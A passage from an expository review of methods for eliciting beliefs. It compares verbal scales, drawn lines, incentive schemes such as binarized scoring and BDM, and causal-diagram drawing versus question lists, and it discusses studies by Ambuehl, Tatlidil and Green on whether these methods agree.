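Verbal scales seem simple to use but can misrepresent what an expert believes. On the scale that Werner and colleagues reproduce, the expert picks one of seven phrases from "strongly negative" to "strong positive", and the analyst converts it to a correlation by subtracting 4 from its position and dividing by 3. "Slightly positive" becomes 0.33, "positive" 0.67 and "strong positive" 1. An expert who calls the relationship between schooling and income strong is therefore recorded as believing that schooling determines income exactly, and an expert who believes the correlation is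 0.5 has no matching phrase.

Answers about several pairs of variables have to be consistent with each other. If schooling and income have a correlation of 0.9, and so do income and health, the correlation between schooling and health can't be below 0.62. A respondent who answers one pair at a time has no way to notice an inconsistency, whether she states numbers or tilts lines.

### One prior, several methods

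Researchers have compared methods for eliciting beliefs about a single quantity since the 1960s. In a 1967 study, Winkler had people assess the same priors in four ways: by giving cumulative probabilities, describing the shape of the density curve, saying how large a sample their knowledge was worth, and saying how a hypothetical new sample would change their estimate. The resulting distributions depended on the method.

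For example, suppose the respondent thinks that about 30 per cent of adults have a degree, and her knowledge is worth a sample of 20 people, six of them graduates. After a hypothetical second sample of 20 with 12 graduates, she should say 18/40, or 45 per cent. If she is slow to revise her opinions and says 36 per cent, the analyst will conclude that her prior is worth 80 people. Her cumulative probabilities might still imply 20, so two of the four methods would give different weights to the same opinion.

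In Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment with numbers drawn from a bag, some people drew histograms, from which the researchers calculated averages and percentiles, while others stated these statistics directly. The histograms gave more accurate answers. This is the best evidence that graphical answers can be more accurate than stated numbers, but the experiment tested only one variable at a time, using numbers people had just seen. It doesn't follow that tilting a line is more accurate than stating a percentage when people report a long-held opinion about two variables.

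In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Richard, Berger and colleagues compared four measures. People gave a best guess, allocated tokens (much like placing chips in bins), or chose between bets in two tasks, one similar to the wheel-of-fortune method and the other to bisection. The choice methods gave stable estimates, while the reliability of best guesses depended on the context. The methods agreed more closely once a statistical model accounted for measurement error.

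A correction of this kind would raise some of the weak correlations between Line + Cone and the series of choices between lines. If each method had a reliability of 0.61, an observed correlation of 0.45 would imply a correlation of 0.74 between the underlying beliefs, but an observed 0.12 would imply only 0.20. The correction assumes that the two methods' errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same person answers both while tired.

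In *From Belief to Distribution*, Stefan points out that nobody has comprehensively evaluated the many prior elicitation methods as psychological measures, and sets out to compare three methods from the SHELF procedure in this way.

### Whether payment helps

Economists usually pay people for accurate beliefs, using rules under which an honest answer gives the best chance of winning. Under the binarized scoring rule, a person who states probability p wins a fixed prize with chance 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't. If she really believes q, stating p lowers her overall chance of winning by

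(p − q)²

A respondent therefore has the best chance of winning if she reports her true belief, but small misreports barely lower that chance. If she believes the probability is 67 per cent and reports 60, her chance of winning falls by half a percentage point, which is worth half a cent on a one-dollar prize.

The main alternative is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The person states a probability as a percentage, and the computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is higher than her answer, she gets a lottery with that percentage chance of winning. Otherwise she wins if the event happens. This is another form of the wheel-of-fortune bet. A dishonest answer reduces her expected winnings by half as much as it would under the other rule.

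190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online experiment in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared both schemes with simply asking people for their beliefs without payment. The experiment used induced beliefs, which means it supplied the odds, so the researchers knew what each person should say. The paid schemes took longer and people found them harder, but they didn't make answers more accurate on average. The binarized scoring rule produced systematically larger errors than unpaid answers did. The other mechanism also produced larger errors, though less systematic ones. People who were good with numbers made smaller errors under that mechanism, but not under the scoring rule.

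The lesson from this is limited because the experiment supplies the odds. People only have to report them, so a complicated payment rule can distract them but can't make them think harder about what they know. Payment might do more when people are asked for an opinion that takes some effort to recall, such as one about schooling and income.

It is also easier to pay people for accuracy when they state a percentage. Paying for the accuracy of a line requires knowing the true slope, which takes a large survey, but a researcher can check "the person with more schooling earns more" by drawing two people from the survey's records and comparing them.

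### What an arrow and a missing arrow assert

A line drawn on a chart shows how two variables are related but not why. Suppose a respondent expects people to earn 400 dollars more a month for each extra year of schooling, but thinks half of this is because children of richer parents stay at school longer and would earn more anyway. She should draw a slope of 400 dollars if she takes the line to show how incomes differ between people, and 200 if she takes it to show what an extra year would do for one person. The researcher cannot tell from the chart which she meant.

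People can make the distinction with a causal diagram. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) explains the usual kind, the directed acyclic graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from schooling to income means that intervening on schooling may change income while everything else in the diagram stays fixed. "Acyclic" means that the arrows never form a loop.

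Leaving out an arrow makes a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect, while an arrow allows an effect of any size, including almost none. For example, a respondent who draws schooling → job status → income, with no arrow from schooling to income, claims that schooling affects income only through job status. If the correlation is 0.6 between schooling and job status and 0.5 between job status and income, and the relationships are linear, the diagram implies a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between schooling and income. In the terms of the earlier question, the person with more schooling should earn more in 60 per cent of random pairs, but in only 50 per cent of pairs with the same job status. If she adds the third arrow, both percentages could take other values.

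Few people who draw such a picture intend anything so exact. The respondent may have left the arrow out because the job seemed the main route, or because the picture was getting crowded. Ambuehl and colleagues doubt that people appreciate how much an absent arrow implies. They also doubt that people appreciate what a diagram implies when two arrows meet, as in schooling → income ← talent. This diagram implies that, among people with the same income, those with less schooling tend to have more talent, which the person who drew it might not have realized.

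The alternatives to drawing also have faults. A researcher can ask for every causal probability as a number, which assumes the least about how people think but soon requires many questions. She can also ask for an explanation in words and turn it into a diagram herself, but another researcher may draw a different diagram from the same explanation. Andre and colleagues asked people what had caused a rise in inflation and had two assistants convert the answers into diagrams. Ambuehl and colleagues report that when one assistant recorded a particular link, the other did so 77 per cent of the time. The assistants produced the same whole diagram for 51 per cent of the answers. When one assistant's diagram contained an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21 per cent of the time.

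### Diagrams that predicted nothing

A 2025 experiment by Ambuehl and Huang, described by Ambuehl and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence against drawn diagrams. Participants spent 100 rounds interacting with a system of three on/off variables. They then stated the probabilities of the variables under every possible intervention and drew a diagram of what influenced what. The stated probabilities predicted participants' choices well, but the diagrams predicted neither the choices nor the stated probabilities.

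The same people produced both the diagrams and the list of beliefs, so differences between groups can't explain the mismatch. The listed beliefs were about three times closer to what some weighted mixture of causal diagrams would imply than to random answers. People's stated beliefs therefore had some of the structure that diagrams are supposed to record, but their own diagrams did not record it. The description gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how complete the failure was.

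Ambuehl and Huang (2026) registered a later version of the experiment for the summer of 2026 and describe its design in *Analysis Plan for “Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions”*. In one problem, participants choose whether to switch on A, and the screen then shows X and Y in that order. A and Y both influence X, and A does not affect Y. The display order should tempt people to believe in the chain A → X → Y instead.

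Suppose that A and Y are each on half the time, independently, and that X is on 90 per cent of the time if at least one of them is on and 10 per cent otherwise. A person who believes the chain A → X → Y will notice that switching on A raises the chance of X from 50 to 90 per cent, and that Y is on 64 per cent of the time when X is on and 17 per cent when it is off. From these figures she will calculate that switching on A raises the chance of Y from about 40 to about 60 per cent, although the true effect is zero. Someone who draws the chain should therefore be willing to pay to switch on A, unlike someone who draws the true diagram, in which A and Y each affect X.

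Ambuehl and Huang plan to repeat their analysis for the participants who draw a path from A to Y. If drawings carry as little information as the 2025 result suggests, these participants should behave like the others. They also plan to ask repeated and redundant belief questions to measure how much of the mismatch comes from people answering the same question differently each time.

### Lamps, bicycles and loneliness

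Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, compared drawing diagrams with answering questions, using objects whose workings are known. In the first experiment, 195 people, after exclusions, saw labelled pictures of four kinds of lamp, each with a table of what its parts do. Some drew arrows between the parts. Others answered questions such as whether the bulb would still give light without the cord, and the researchers built a diagram from their answers. The second experiment, with 233 people, used ten objects, including a hand mixer and a bicycle.

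| | Drawn, lamps | Questions, lamps | Drawn, ten objects | Questions, ten objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True links reported | 54% | 75% | 29% | 54% |
| False links reported | 12% | 18% | 9% | 23% |
| Average number of links | 4.7 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 21.8 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.46 | 2.14 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

People who answered questions found more of the true links but also reported more false ones. To separate accuracy from readiness to say yes, the researchers used d′, a measure from the psychology of perception. It equals z(share of true links reported) − z(share of false links reported), where z converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve below which that share of the curve lies. d′ is zero for someone who guesses and higher for someone who is better at telling true links from false ones.

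Questions gave a higher d′ than drawing in both experiments, but the advantage in the second was modest and significant for only three of the ten objects. The researchers replaced shares of 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99 to keep z finite, then calculated d′ for each person and averaged the results. Calculating d′ from the average shares in the table instead gives 0.79 for drawing and 0.84 for questions, which is hardly a difference. The same calculation for the lamps gives 1.28 and 1.59, still a clear advantage for questions.

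The scoring standard also favoured the questions. The researchers agreed on the correct diagrams among themselves and checked them against expert knowledge online. Their diagram of a kerosene lamp includes an arrow from the fuel to the chimney preventing smoke, because without fuel there is no smoke to prevent. Asking what would still happen if the fuel were gone leads to that arrow. Someone drawing how a lamp works could reasonably leave it out, since removing the fuel doesn't change the chimney's ability to prevent smoke, but they would lose a point.

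To build diagrams from the answers, the researchers also assumed that no part affects another both directly and through a third. This holds for their objects but would be a bad assumption about schooling, jobs and income. The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of parts, and a bicycle with 12 parts needs 144.

Tatlidil and colleagues think the questions did better because they made people consider every pair, whereas people who draw can overlook links. This fits the counts in the table, where people who drew included fewer than half as many links for the more complex objects.

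In an older comparison, *Eliciting and Representing the Causal Understanding of a Social Concept* (Green, Muncer and colleagues, 2003), 150 psychology students drew diagrams of how 13 factors, such as shyness and lack of opportunity, cause loneliness, and rated each arrow from 0 to 100. Another 138 students rated every pair in a grid. The study had no right answers to measure against, but the two methods largely agreed. Factor analysis suggested that the students' varied diagrams all reflected one shared view of loneliness, and the grids gave the same result once the researchers allowed for habits such as preferring one end of the rating scale.

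Ambuehl and colleagues cite this study, along with the one on lamps, as favouring lists, but Green and colleagues do not summarise it that way. Different students used each method, so the study shows that the groups agreed but not whether one person's diagram would match her own grid. The group averages could match even if every individual would answer differently with each method.

Green and colleagues also describe earlier work in which drawings did predict people's judgements. In a 1995 study by Green and McManus, people drew diagrams of the causes of heart disease and rated the strength of each arrow. The total strength of a factor, through all its routes, predicted how effective people thought it would be to act on that factor. A 1998 study of job prospects had a similar result. Both studies predicted ratings, which may be easier to keep consistent with a diagram than choices with consequences.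 Including the strengths probably helped as well, because two people can draw the same arrow when one believes the effect is 2 per cent and the other 60 per cent, and a diagram without strengths doesn't show the difference.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

Suppose that the respondent tilts the line to a correlation of 0.5 and then says that the person with more schooling earns more in 55 per cent of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16. Sometimes it makes sense to ask which answer is wrong. In Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment and on the lamps, there was a correct or at least an agreed answer, and one method came closer to it. If a researcher can first teach people the relationship, a recovery test would show which method is wrong and by how much.

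Both answers might instead be accurate but describe different beliefs. The line may show what the respondent thinks schooling does to income, and the percentage how much she thinks incomes differ between people, or she may have had graduates in mind for one and neighbours for the other. A researcher can test this by making the question more specific. If the gap closes when the question specifies "two people picked at random, whatever the reason for their incomes", the methods were measuring different beliefs. In Ambuehl and Huang's experiment, this explanation would require a belief about causes that shows up in the diagram but affects neither what people say about interventions nor what they do, and such a belief seems to be of little use to the person who holds it. More likely, people read the arrows differently from the researchers, perhaps as "these two seem connected" or "this one appeared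 first".

People may also have had no settled belief until someone asked. Tatlidil and colleagues suggest this about their own results, and propose that people construct a picture of a causal system in response to the method. Their data can also be explained by oversight, since nearly everyone knows that a lamp goes out without its cord, and a person who leaves out that arrow has probably forgotten to draw something she knew. Constructed beliefs are a much more plausible explanation for answers about income tax and poverty, where best guesses about the correlation were spread almost evenly from −1 to 1. There is also evidence that people can judge models they would struggle to produce. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, gave people several conflicting causal models, and many worked out which correlations each model predicted and rejected the models that contradicted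 the data. People's poor drawings may therefore reflect the lack of a ready-made model to copy more than an inability to understand one.

Researchers can use order effects to tell these explanations apart. They could divide people into four groups: one draws and then states, one states and then draws, one draws twice, and one states twice. The last two groups show how well each method agrees with itself. If those correlations are 0.7 for drawing and 0.6 for stating, noise alone would limit the correlation between the two methods to √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.65. An observed correlation of 0.3 would mean that the methods differ for some reason besides noise.

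Comparing people who draw a line before stating percentages with people who state percentages straight away shows whether answering changes the belief. If people already hold a belief, drawing first should make little difference to the percentages they state. If they make one up on the spot, the percentages they state after drawing should follow their drawings and differ from those of people who didn't draw first. Some of the resemblance between drawings and percentages could come from people trying to look consistent, so a long unrelated task between the two answers would help.

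A statistician who wants a usable prior can proceed before this is resolved. If a respondent said 55 per cent but drew a line that implies 67, the statistician can point out the difference and ask which figure to keep. The answer may be an opinion the respondent formed during the conversation, which is acceptable in a prior for a regression model but not in a study of judgement.
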